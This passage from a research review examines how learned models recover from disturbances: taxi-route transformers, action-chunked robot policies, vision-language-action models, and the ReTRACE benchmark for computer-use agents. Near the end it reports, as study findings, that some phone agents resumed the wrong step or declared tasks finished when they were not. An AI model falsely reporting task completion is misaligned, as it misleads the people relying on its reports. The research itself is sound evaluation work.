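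The model tracks the taxi by keeping a running estimate of its position. When the researchers erased the position information from earlier steps of rides about 30 moves long, they could read the current intersection only 15% of the time, down from nearly 100%. Keeping the six most recent positions brought this back to 92%. A model that added up all its moves from the origin would not have depended so heavily on those stored positions.

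### A compass that points to the destination

An accurate map and position would keep the taxi on real streets, but they would not get it to its destination. For that, the model has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a signal for the direction of the destination from the current intersection. To find it, they sorted moments in the training rides into 16 groups by that direction, θ_b, and calculated the average activity μ_b for each group. They then combined the averages into two axes:

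v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b

v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

They scaled both axes to the same length, then read the compass as the angle of the point (h·v_cos, h·v_sin), where h is the activity minus its average. On new rides, the median error was 18°. When they set the compass to a chosen direction for up to 12 moves, the taxi's overall course was also typically within 18° of that direction.

With the compass removed, the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, while more than 99% of moves remained legal. Removing a random part of the model's activity, equal in size, made no difference. For destinations only 3 to 6 moves away, the model still arrived 68% of the time without its compass, perhaps because a wandering taxi often passes through nearby intersections.

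The compass is the kind of inner state that Okasha recommended looking for, and it suggests how the model recovers from a detour. The model's position signal favors moves that are legal at the current intersection, and the compass favors those that lead toward the destination. In principle, the two signals are enough to correct a wrong turn without comparing whole routes in advance, so the model could be using feedback to reach a target without search. But Beckmann and colleagues did not test whether it also searches.

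Another signal affects how directly the taxi travels. The model learned from random walks, so its rides wander. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, they were 3.7 times as long as the shortest path. The researchers cut this to 1.3 times by adjusting the signal, with only a small drop in the share of rides that ended at the destination. Adjusting it the other way made the rides longer, and only 42% ended at the destination. Under a tight limit on moves, the same model could pass or fail a recovery test depending on how much it wanders.

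### How the random-walk model loses its place

Beckmann and colleagues then ran 10,000 rides with 75% adversarial detours. The random-walk model stopped at the destination in 64% of them, made an illegal move in 26% and stopped somewhere else in 11%.

A single forced move did not disturb the position signal any more than a move the model had chosen. But many forced moves in a row weakened the signal. They left the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, on a route the model gave a very low probability. In 32% of the situations on these rides, the taxi had already made at least 40 moves and still had at least 20 to go, compared with 0.4% on ordinary random walks.

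A weak signal causes errors because the signatures of different intersections overlap. The model's activity at each step consists of 1,600 numbers, but the signatures of 4,516 intersections differ mostly along 244 directions of that activity. When the signal for the true intersection fades, random variation can make the signature of another intersection the strongest. The model may then choose a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. Many of these errors are harmless, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar signatures, and the model can often work out the correct position from the previous few steps.

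If the failures happen because the model loses track of its position, restoring the position should prevent them. Adding the correct intersection's signature to the model's activity after every move raised success on the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%.

The improvement supports their explanation, but it eliminated only about a quarter of the failures. The rest may have other causes, or adding the signature at a single stage of the calculation may not have fully restored the position. Stronger edits at the moment of an illegal move, which removed the random variation or restored the weakened signal, made such moves much less likely. The researchers did not report how many more rides would have arrived as a result.

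The 63.1% baseline is also higher than the 51% that Vafa and colleagues reported for the same model and detour rate. Their figure had a standard error of 5 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

We also can't attribute every arrival to the model. As the remaining moves run out, the experimenters allow only detours from which the taxi can still reach its destination, and this rule may help bring the taxi closer. Neither team reports a control in which a program chose legal moves at random under the same rule.

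### A goal signal in models that never recover

When Beckmann and colleagues set a compass in the shortest-path models, it steered them almost as well as the one in the random-walk model. A compass with no effect would give an average error of 90°. The shortest-path models had scored near zero on this test, and those scores alone could easily suggest that they had no lasting goal.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
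|---|---|---|---|
| Error when following a compass set by the researchers | 26° | 23° | 18° |
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 13% | 17% | 99.6% |
| Intersections whose legal moves the model represents exactly | 18% | 22% | 99% |
| Valid rides with 75% adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The shortest-path models differ from the random-walk model far more in how well they represent intersections and legal moves than in how well they follow a compass. They may therefore fail because they lose track of the taxi or misjudge which streets exist, so a score of zero on the detour test doesn't show that they lacked a goal signal.

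The researchers set the compass by hand and allowed only legal moves, so the result shows that the models act on a direction, but not that their own compass still points the right way after a detour. If a model has lost its position, it may also have lost the direction of its destination, because that direction depends on where it is.

It is also uncertain how badly these models track position on ordinary rides. Vafa and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the shortest-path model's activity, and it identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but the signature method finds much less information about position. The information may be present in a form that signatures capture poorly or that the model makes little use of. Measuring the position and compass signals just after a detour would help settle this.

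Beckmann and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a smaller random-walk model from scratch and testing it as it learned.

| Training step | Error when following the compass | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Rides that arrive despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78° | 0.4% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 25° | 9% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 19° | 71% | 29% |
| 45,000 | 19° | 98% | 60% |
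| 300,000 | 18° | 99.6% | 77% |

At step 1,500, the model already followed its compass fairly well and represented the exact set of legal moves at 87% of intersections, but it almost never recovered from detours. It recovered more often later, as its position signal became reliable. Other abilities may have improved at the same time, so the timing doesn't prove that the model had failed for lack of a reliable position signal. Still, the results show that a model can have a working goal signal long before it can pass a recovery test.

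A simple change to the test would help distinguish a model that has lost track of the taxi's position from one that has no goal, without examining its internals. After a detour, the experimenters could restrict the model to legal moves and record whether the taxi gets closer to its destination. The taxi should make progress if the model encodes roughly where the destination is but has an inaccurate street map, and would wander if the model has no goal signal.

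### Which reading of the failures holds up

Evidence from inside the random-walk model contradicts the claim that its map is incoherent. The model represents nearly every intersection and most of the connections between them, and editing its internal representation of its position changes its moves in ways that match an accurate map. Its strange reconstructed map is compatible with this evidence. When a model confuses two intersections, it makes moves that fit the wrong one, so its errors are likely to follow patterns. Vafa and colleagues' comparison used random errors, which would not reproduce such patterns.

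The result of the test with two routes to the same intersection also depends heavily on how far away the destination is. Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination. The random-walk model passed 98% of the time when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away and 17% when it was more than 60 moves away. In almost every case, its activity at the end of both routes identified the same, correct intersection, so the disagreement must usually have arisen later, during the long continuation.

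Part of the dispute is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues count a map as recovered only if the model accepts exactly the sequences of moves that the real streets allow. The random-walk model fails by that standard. Beckmann and colleagues agree that it makes illegal moves, but they object to inferring from those moves that the map inside the model is wrong.

The original interpretation still looks largely right for the two models trained on shortest paths. Predictions of where a move would lead, based on the models' activity, were correct only 24% and 12% of the time, compared with 89% for the random-walk model. These low scores could partly reflect the difficulty of reading the models' positions, but nothing in the reanalysis suggests that either model contains an accurate map. Detours also affected these two models most.

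### Training models to keep track of their state

If lost position causes many of the failures, training that encourages a model to keep track of its position should help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Their method, NextLat, trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. A small extra network p takes the current state h_t and the next move x_{t+1} and predicts the state that follows:

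ĥ_{t+1} = p(h_t, x_{t+1})

Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the state h_{t+1} that the transformer produces. The small network has no access to earlier moves, so h_t has to contain whatever matters for the rest of the ride, mainly the current intersection and the destination. The small network is not needed after training.

Teoh and colleagues trained all their models on random walks and tested them with 75% random detours. An ordinary transformer completed 85% of rides. NextLat, which learns to predict internal states, completed 95%, but so did a model that learned to predict several future tokens at once, so predicting internal states had no special advantage on this test. The ordinary transformer's score was higher than the 74% that Vafa and colleagues had reported, but the two are not directly comparable because Teoh and colleagues used a narrower network with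 the same number of layers, trained it for six passes instead of one, and tested it only on destinations at most 50 moves away.

Beckmann and colleagues found that NextLat's advantage over an ordinary transformer of the same size nearly disappeared with adversarial detours, where their success rates were 78.5% and 77.5%. NextLat's position signal pointed to the wrong intersection on 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the ordinary transformer. However, it returned to the right one within five moves after only 77% of these errors, compared with 91% for the ordinary transformer, so making fewer errors did not lead to many more arrivals.

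Both of those models learned from random walks. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, changed the training objective but trained only on shortest paths. With 1% detours, ordinary training gave 69.2% valid rides. Their best method, which predicts eight tokens at once and ties those predictions to the model's later internal states, gave 73.3%. If about 68% of these rides had no detour, as in the earlier calculation, the best model completed only about a sixth of the rides with detours.

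## Robot policies trained on demonstrations

The taxi models took account of every move so far before choosing the next one. Robot policies trained on demonstrations often predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the policy receives a new observation. Until then, the robot can't respond to anything that has happened since the policy predicted the chunk. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report that nearly every large-scale effort to train robot policies since 2023 has used this technique, known as action chunking.

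### What a chunk costs

The execution horizon is the number of actions the robot carries out before the policy predicts a new chunk. It can be shorter than the chunk, in which case the robot discards the remaining actions. The policy's context length is the number of recent observations it receives for each prediction.

In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the methods that made chunks popular. Their policy produces a chunk much as an image generator produces a picture, starting from random numbers and repeatedly removing noise until a usable sequence of actions remains. An execution horizon of eight steps worked best on most of the tasks they tested.

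Their policy issued ten commands per second on a real robot. Eight commands take 0.8 seconds, so the policy does not detect a push that comes just after one observation until the next, up to 0.8 seconds later. If pushes come at random moments, the average delay is 0.4 seconds. Calculating the next chunk of commands adds about 0.1 seconds.

Chi and colleagues worked out what a perfect chunk contains in a simple case. Let s be the system's deviation from its target, with s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t, and let the expert always choose a_t = −Ks_t. A policy that observes s_t has to predict the expert's action t′ steps later, which is

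a_{t+t′} = −K(A − BK)^{t′} s_t

This formula includes A and B, which describe how the system moves and responds to actions, so the policy has to learn something about the effects of its actions. The chunk is a forecast of the corrections the expert would make if nothing unexpected happened.

Suppose an agent on a line covers half the remaining distance to its target at each step. From 8 units away, its next four moves are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. If someone pushes it back 3 units after the first move, an agent that planned all four moves as a chunk still makes the other three as planned and ends 3.5 units short of the target. An agent that checks its position before every move ends about 0.9 units short.

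With a real arm, moving the object tests the policy better than pushing the arm does. Chi and colleagues' policy outputs gripper positions, and a separate controller moves the arm to them. If someone shoves the arm in the middle of a chunk, the controller pulls it toward the next commanded position without any new observation from the policy. The arm would recover the same way if the commands came from a recording, as with the oscillators that drove walking robots. If the object moves instead, the controller does not correct for it, so recovery depends on the policy.

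### Disturbance trials with Diffusion Policy

Chi and colleagues moved an object by hand during a task called Push-T, in which a real robot arm pushes a T-shaped piece across a table into a marked area, then moves its tip to a parking zone. The policy learned from 136 human demonstrations and succeeded in 95% of the scored trials. They tried three disturbances separately from those trials.

The researchers first waved a hand in front of the front camera for three seconds. The arm jittered a little but stayed on course. They then shifted the T-shaped block while the arm was making its final adjustments, and the arm began pushing from the opposite direction. They also moved the block after the arm had finished pushing and was on its way to the parking zone. The arm turned back, pushed the block into place again and then parked, a sequence that no demonstration had shown.

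This last trial is good evidence against replay, even without a replay control. A replayed recording would have moved the arm on to the parking zone and left the T out of place. A policy that parked after a fixed number of steps would have failed too. The camera trial is weaker evidence, because the T was still where the camera had last shown it.

The researchers gave no success rates for these disturbances, so the trials show that the policy could recover but not how often it would. They also didn't move the marked area, so the arm may have been pushing the T toward a remembered place on the table without using the markings.

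Robots trained with the same method did not always recover from their own mistakes. A robot turning mugs upside down could pick up one it had dropped, although the demonstrations didn't include this. But when a two-armed robot missed its first grasp while unrolling a mat, it tended to get stuck repeating the same movement. A policy can receive new observations after every chunk of actions and still predict the same failed grasp.

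### Why looking less often can help

Park and Levine's cloned policies failed almost completely when they took a new observation at every step, although we might expect frequent observations to help a robot correct its course. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced much of this problem to the people who give the demonstrations.

The researchers trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg into a table top, pushing a T, fitting a gear between other gears, and doing four chores in a kitchen. Each policy received the last two observations and predicted 15 actions. They varied how many of those actions, from 1 to 15, the robot carried out before taking a new observation, and ran 500 episodes for each setting.

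When the policies learned from human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate execution horizon. The researchers then replaced the human with an automated expert that acted only on information the policy also received. This expert was a script in three of the tasks and a policy trained by reinforcement learning in Push-T. With the automated expert's demonstrations, success was highest when the robot took a new observation at every step or nearly every step, and it fell almost steadily as the execution horizon grew.

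The automated experts differed from people in many ways besides memory, so Zeng and colleagues also gave the table-leg script some human habits. It sometimes waited up to 16 steps before moving on, and it repeated its alignment movements a number of times that the policy could not observe. With these changes, the intermediate peak returned.

A policy with little memory can have trouble imitating a pause. Suppose a demonstrator stops for ten steps to line up a part, then moves on. A policy that receives only the last two observations gets the same input for most of the pause, so it can't distinguish three steps of waiting from nine. If it learns to move on with probability 1/10 at each step, its average pause is the right length, but about 4% of its pauses last more than 30 steps (0.9³⁰). A policy that chooses more than ten actions just before the pause, and carries them out without observing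 again, can reproduce the whole pause and the movement after it.

A policy that repeated a movement once was likely to repeat it many times. Some arms kept lining up the table leg until time ran out. In the kitchen, an arm moving toward a light switch suddenly turned toward a stove knob and hit something. These policies failed even though they acted on new observations at every step. In a recovery test that scored only whether the arm reached its goal, they would do no better than a replay of recorded movements.

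### Longer context, shorter chunks

If a short memory is the problem, a policy that receives more past observations should benefit less from committing to long chunks. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task. With two observations, the best execution horizon was six. With 16 or 20 observations, which cover roughly the last two seconds, it fell to one or two.

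Longer context also requires more data, because the policy has to learn from a much larger range of inputs. With 200 demonstrations from the script with human habits, policies with long context still did worse at execution horizons below four. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best of them used 12 to 20 observations, carried out fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded in 93.2% of episodes. The best policy with two observations carried out six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%.

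The difference between 93.2% and 90.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors if each rate comes from 500 episodes. Both figures are also the best of many combinations of settings, which tends to inflate them. The comparison shows that a policy that observes often can do at least about as well as one that executes longer chunks of actions, but it is weak evidence that observing often is better.

Two tasks with real robots gave larger differences. In one, a two-armed robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. In the other, it had to slide a slip of paper into a barely larger plastic bag without creasing the paper. The table shows success rates over 20 trials per setting.

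| Task | Observations in context | 2 actions before looking | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so the 95% interval for 90% runs from 70% to 97%, and for 75% it runs from 53% to 89%. But in both tasks, the best number of actions to execute at a time fell from eight to two when the policy used eight observations instead of two. Twelve observations were no better than eight, probably because the policies had too little data to make use of them. In one of the two simulated versions of Push-T, adding observations lowered success substantially, although it still favored executing fewer actions at a time.

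### Memory or compounding error?

Before this study, researchers usually explained the benefit of chunks as a reduction in compounding error. A policy that observes less often makes fewer decisions, so its mistakes have fewer chances to build on each other. If this were the main reason, training the policy to correct its mistakes should help most when it observes often, and the best execution horizon should become shorter.

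Zeng and colleagues tested this on the table-leg task with a human-gated version of DAgger, in which a person decides where the expert should take over. They ran a policy until it had failed 50 times, and a person marked the step at which each failed run first went wrong. They reset the simulation to that step and let the scripted expert finish the task. They added 40 of these corrections to the training data, trained the policy further and repeated the process twice more. They did this for each combination of five execution horizons and two kinds of expert, so one person labeled 1,500 failed runs.

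The corrections slightly shifted the advantage toward shorter execution horizons for policies that had learned from the script without memory, but caused no noticeable shift for those that had learned from the script with human habits. The corrections mostly reduced missed insertions and failures to screw in the leg, while the endless realigning continued. That makes sense, because the expert giving the corrections had the same hidden habits, so the policy still couldn't tell when to stop realigning.

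The amount of data mattered more. With 100 demonstrations from the script without memory, the best execution horizon was four steps. With 200 or more, policies did best when they made a new observation at every step or nearly every step. Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding error matters when data is scarce, but that memory otherwise has a stronger effect. Their direct comparison used a single task and at most 120 corrections per policy, so it doesn't settle how the two effects compare in other settings.

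### How chunks can limit drift

Zhang and colleagues give the best argument that errors compound. Their proof that action chunks can keep errors from growing applies to systems that are stable on their own, such as system A from earlier, whose state has two parts, p and q. An imitating policy that observes the state at every step applies the rule v = −0.75q, where v is its action, and any error in p grows by 50% per step.

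In the demonstrations, the expert's first action is −0.75q, which brings the system to rest, and all its later actions are 0. A copy that predicts chunks of ℓ actions therefore learns to output −0.75q followed by ℓ − 1 zeros. During the zeros it leaves the system alone, and the system settles. From one look to the next, p is multiplied by

(ℓ + 1) × 0.75^ℓ

This is 1.5 for ℓ = 1, as before, and about 1.58 for ℓ = 4, so the error still grows. It is 0.90 for ℓ = 8 and 0.41 for ℓ = 12, so the error shrinks. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' general result, which requires chunks to be longer than a minimum length that depends on the system. They found that this length is usually modest, because it grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

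Longer action chunks work here because they stop the imitating policy from interfering while the system itself removes the error. A robot that returns to its course this way has recovered through passive stability, so its return is little evidence of whether the policy can correct a disturbance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested chunks on Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. Their expert was a deterministic policy that acted on the current state, and the policies trained to copy it also saw the full state, so they should not have needed memory of earlier states to imitate it. With 50 or 100 demonstrations, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved success. Predicting a long chunk but carrying out only its first action did not bring the same benefit.

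The arm in Tool Hang had a controller that moved the gripper to commanded positions, which made the combined system stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had no such controller, and action chunks made its performance much worse. This supports the idea that chunks limit drift only when something else keeps the system stable between observations.

Zeng and colleagues offer two reasons why chunks worked better on Tool Hang even though the expert had no memory. One is the small number of demonstrations, which fits their own result with 100. The other is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and discarding its failures could make the remaining demonstrations look as if they came from an expert with memory. This second reason is hard to accept if the expert is deterministic, because it then takes the same action in a given state however the run later ends. Removing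 the failed runs changes which states the demonstrations cover but not what the expert does in them.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues showed that action chunks can limit compounding error even when the expert has no memory, but they accept that memory probably also matters. Zeng and colleagues found that memory mattered more when policies were trained on at least 200 demonstrations and the expert behaved like a person. Many robotics researchers still train on 50 to 100 demonstrations, and both effects are probably large in that range.

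Lazzati and colleagues point to the simpler fact that most actions in a chunk depend on an old observation. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, they found that an observation from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current observation did. They then ran policies that chose a new action at every step but always from an observation several steps old. These succeeded at least as often as policies that carried out chunks.

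A policy with a ten-step delay always starts to respond to a push ten steps late, but then updates its actions at every step. A policy that executes actions in chunks of ten may respond almost at once or up to ten steps late, depending on when the push comes. The two policies could therefore have the same success rate in undisturbed runs but different recovery times.

### What undisturbed runs can show about feedback

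Zeng and colleagues' evidence about feedback is indirect, because they did not push a robot or move an object during any test episode. But they found that robots with long execution horizons failed in ways that new observations could have prevented. In the table-leg task, the arm missed the socket, or the table top slid away while the arm was turning the leg. These failures were rare when the policy received new observations often, because the arm could then correct its aim or follow the table top.

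A sliding table top is a kind of disturbance, but nobody controlled the size or timing of the slides. A policy that looks often may also have made the table slide less, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from recovering from slides and how much from preventing them.

An experimenter could test this directly by moving the object just before the policy receives a new observation in some episodes and just after in others. If the execution horizon is eight commands and the robot carries out ten per second, a policy that corrects for the move should change course about 0.8 seconds later in the second case. If the arm changes course at the same time in both cases, something other than the new observation, such as the arm's controller, is probably responsible.

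The execution horizon also affects comparisons between policies, because a policy's recovery rate depends partly on it. Suppose the object will roll off the table unless the arm responds within half a second. At ten commands per second, a policy that takes a new observation every eight steps will often respond too late, even if its predictions are excellent. With an execution horizon of two, the same policy might respond in time, but it might also start to dither, as policies with short context did in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

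### Vision-language-action models and remembered positions

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", as input. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, where many succeed more than 90% of the time.

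*LIBERO-PRO* points out that the LIBERO test is almost the same as the training. The instructions and objects are identical, and the objects' starting positions differ by a barely visible amount. When the researchers moved the objects farther, the arms reached for where the objects had been in training. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units. The newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded at displacements up to about 0.4 units.

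Other changes had equally little effect on what the arms did. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It also picked up the salad dressing when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

*LIBERO-PRO* concludes that the models rely on memorized action sequences and layouts. The results show that the models often ignored where the object was, but a model could do this either by replaying a sequence of movements or by using feedback to steer the gripper to a memorized place. A model of the second kind would resemble the agent on the line with 10 built into its rule.

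Moving the object before the episode begins can't distinguish these two models, because both would reach for the old place and fail to pick the object up. Shoving the gripper during the reach could distinguish them, if the experimenter also ran a replay control to rule out correction by the arm's controller. The model that steers would still arrive at the remembered place, while the replay might miss it.

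A model that does look at the object might do so only once, at the start. To find out, researchers have to move the object after the arm has started moving. In the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trials where this happened, OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA) rarely recovered. LingBot-VA could often use a new target location it saw at the start but was much less able to change course later.

Some models cope with changed layouts better than the *LIBERO-PRO* results suggest. In *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 succeeded 97.9% of the time on one group of LIBERO tasks with altered object layouts and 72.2% on another. These layouts came from a different benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, so the changes may have been smaller than those in *LIBERO-PRO* or of a different kind. Failure at one displacement doesn't show that a model ignores object positions altogether, because it may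 have learned to adjust its reach within a limited range, as π0.5 seems to have done in *LIBERO-PRO*.

### How successful runs change

A smooth grasp and a fumbled one count equally toward a success rate, so Higham and colleagues looked only at successful runs and measured how the robot's behavior changed when conditions did. They altered one thing before each episode, such as the camera angle, the lighting, the arm's starting position or the wording of the instruction. They compared how long the robot took, how jerky its movements were and how much it opened and closed its gripper.

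When the camera angle was changed, π0.5 and a model called VLANeXt had nearly the same success rate on one group of tasks, but their successful runs looked very different. The table shows the typical change from runs under normal conditions.

| Measure, with a changed camera angle | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration of successful runs | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Average jerkiness of the gripper's path | +24.1% | +3.2% |
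| Total opening and closing of the gripper | +37.8% | +2.5% |

More gripper movement may mean that the robot missed or dropped the object and tried again. In one π0.5 run that counted as a success, the arm dropped a bowl and picked it up again. If many runs were like this, π0.5 was making more mistakes with the new camera angle and recovering from some of them. That would be evidence of feedback, because a replay can't go back for a dropped bowl. But Higham and colleagues didn't count drops or repeated grasps, and gripper movement is only a rough substitute for those counts.

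Changing the arm's starting position cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.8% to 21.1%, and its gripper moved about 80% more in the runs that still succeeded. On the same tasks, π0.5 succeeded 84.9% of the time. Both models may have had to bring the arm back from an unusual position, which resembles recovery after a push. But the change came before the first action, so a policy that planned its whole movement at the start could also have coped with it.

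A robot can seem steadier when it is recovering less often if we look only at its successful runs. Suppose that in 100 normal runs, a robot succeeds on the first grasp 80 times, taking 10 seconds each, and on the second grasp 20 times, taking 16 seconds each. Its average time is 11.2 seconds. In 100 runs under poor lighting, it succeeds on the first grasp 75 times and on the second 5 times. The average successful run then takes about 10.4 seconds, so the robot looks faster even though it has lost most of its ability to recover.

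Something like this may have happened in the experiments. On one group of tasks, changed lighting reduced the variation in gripper movement between successful runs by 28% for π0.5 and 21% for VLANeXt. Higham and colleagues suggest that runs with a fumble may have started to fail, leaving mostly clean runs among the successes. They also say the lighting itself may have made the robots behave more uniformly. Counting second grasps in all runs, including failed ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

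## Computer-use agents led into an error state

An agent working on a computer may not need to undo an error to finish its task. If a stray click opens the wrong menu, the agent can often carry on with a keyboard shortcut, whereas a robot that drops a bowl has to pick it up before it can finish. So checking whether a computer-use agent returned to its earlier state can give a different result from checking whether it finished the task.

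Computer-use agents are language models that receive screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReTRACE, a test of whether these agents can restore an earlier state after something goes wrong. Its tasks come from OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, two benchmarks of work in ordinary desktop software, such as formatting slides. Each task includes a program that checks the result.

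### How ReTRACE works

The agent first does a task by itself. If it succeeds, the researchers replay its recorded actions three times from the same start and keep the run only if all three replays succeed. About 64% of the candidate cases passed this filter, so replaying the actions without using the screen could reproduce most of these successes.

The researchers then choose an intermediate step as the target state and replay the actions up to that point. A second copy of the same model takes over there, with instructions to go off track and make the screen look completely different. It usually gets one action in the short version of the test and up to five in the long version. The original agent then takes control again.

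The agent has to pass two checks after it stops or runs out of steps. Its final screen must match the target screenshot with a similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. The researchers also replay the rest of the original actions from the state the agent reached, and the benchmark's program must confirm that the task is complete. An agent that did nothing would score close to zero, because the researchers removed cases where the disturbed screen closely resembled the target.

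The replay is necessary because a screenshot shows only part of a computer's state. Suppose the task is to attach a report to an email, and the second copy uses a terminal window to delete the report. If the agent just closes the terminal, the screen looks right again, but the file is still missing and the replayed clicks can't attach it.

However, replay detects hidden changes only if they affect the task. If the second copy had deleted a holiday photo instead, the agent could pass without restoring it. This is a significant gap, since Bang and colleagues study restoration partly because agents can finish a task but overwrite files the user wanted to keep.

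### What the agents did

Bang and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In implicit recovery, the agent kept its original instructions and continued. In explicit recovery, it received instructions to return to the target state, which was shown in a screenshot.

Agents left to continue rarely restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time on average. Explicit instructions raised success by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks, with the largest gains for the general models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B. Bang and colleagues conclude that these agents can restore states but don't normally do so.

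They also suggest that training on runs that only move forward weakened this ability in the specialist models, much as narrow demonstrations leave cloned policies unable to correct mistakes. The evidence for this is thin. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is also a specialist, yet with explicit instructions it restored the state in 27–32% of the short OSWorld cases, depending on its settings, compared with 0–4% for EvoCUA-32B. EvoCUA-32B may instead be bad at following an instruction so unlike those it trained on.

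The step limit had a surprising effect on implicit recovery. The table shows how often each agent restored the earlier state on OSWorld.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
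| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Extra steps should have helped agents that were trying to restore the state. The researchers score only the final state, so an agent that closes a stray window on its first step and resumes the task on its second will have left the target state by its tenth. The decline for the three general models is what we would expect if they were continuing the task, although aimless wandering could also produce it. The agents' written reasoning also bore little resemblance to the instructions for restoring a state, which suggests that they seldom tried to restore it.

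### Effects on whole tasks

Successfully restoring an earlier state can help an agent. Bang and colleagues took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and restored the computer themselves to a state partway through each task by replaying the agent's early actions. With only a few attempts, the agent succeeded more often from that state than from the beginning. The advantage shrank as they allowed more attempts, up to five.

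They then had the agents restore the state themselves. A separate model monitored each run for errors, and when it found one, a copy of the agent had up to ten steps to return to an earlier state. The table shows how many OSWorld tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Without restoration | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
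| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

The two specialists got worse, which Bang and colleagues attribute to their weak recovery. But each figure averages two runs, with a reported spread of up to about 4 points, so none of these differences is reliable. The clearest gain came from another experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, in which success rose from 39.4% to 44.3% when the copy received the history up to the target state. Success rose by less than 2 points when the copy received a summary of that history, the history up to the error, or no history.

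The procedure may have caused some of the harm. After each attempt, the researchers cut the agent's history back to the target step and told the agent that the computer had been restored. This was false if the attempt had failed. For example, one agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman in a font list that was no longer open.

### Agreement with human judges

Bang and colleagues had twelve people judge whether agents had restored the target state. The judges saw only cases where ReTRACE and another scoring method disagreed, with 50 cases per comparison. Every verdict was either success or failure, so it agreed with exactly one of the two methods, and a 50% agreement rate would mean a tie.

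The judges sided with ReTRACE 82% of the time against replay alone, 63% against the screen comparison alone, and 54% against GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. With 50 cases, 54% is indistinguishable from a tie. The judges' instructions also described visual similarity as the primary signal, which favored a method that compares screens.

ReTRACE can disagree with replay alone only when the original actions complete the task but the screen doesn't match. In most of these cases, the judges agreed that the agent had not restored the state. They were probably right, but this means ReTRACE gives a failing score to some agents that reached a state from which even replaying the original actions could finish the task.

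### Restoring a state and reaching a goal

Suppose an agent has to save a document as a PDF, and in the original run it used the File menu. This time, the second copy of the model opens a web browser just before the agent would have used the menu. The agent goes back to the document, saves the PDF with a keyboard shortcut and stops. It has reached its goal, but it fails the test because the final screen doesn't match the target screen. Similarly, the agent that was pushed sideways in a room headed straight for its target without returning to its old path.

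Low scores for implicit recovery are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent was pursuing its goal. In some cases there may have been nothing to repair. The researchers dropped cases in which the task was complete after the disturbance, but they would have kept a half-finished task even if the disturbance had done no damage.

A high score is not good evidence that an agent is pursuing the original goal either, because a recording carries out the rest of the task. An agent could restore the screen, forget the task and still pass. Some phone agents have failed in a similar way. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, interrupted eight phone agents with pop-ups, dropped actions and changed layouts, which lowered their success rates by 13 to 36 percentage points. Some agents correctly dismissed a pop-up, then resumed the wrong part of the task, started over or declared it finished,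 even though they had completed the same task without the interruption.

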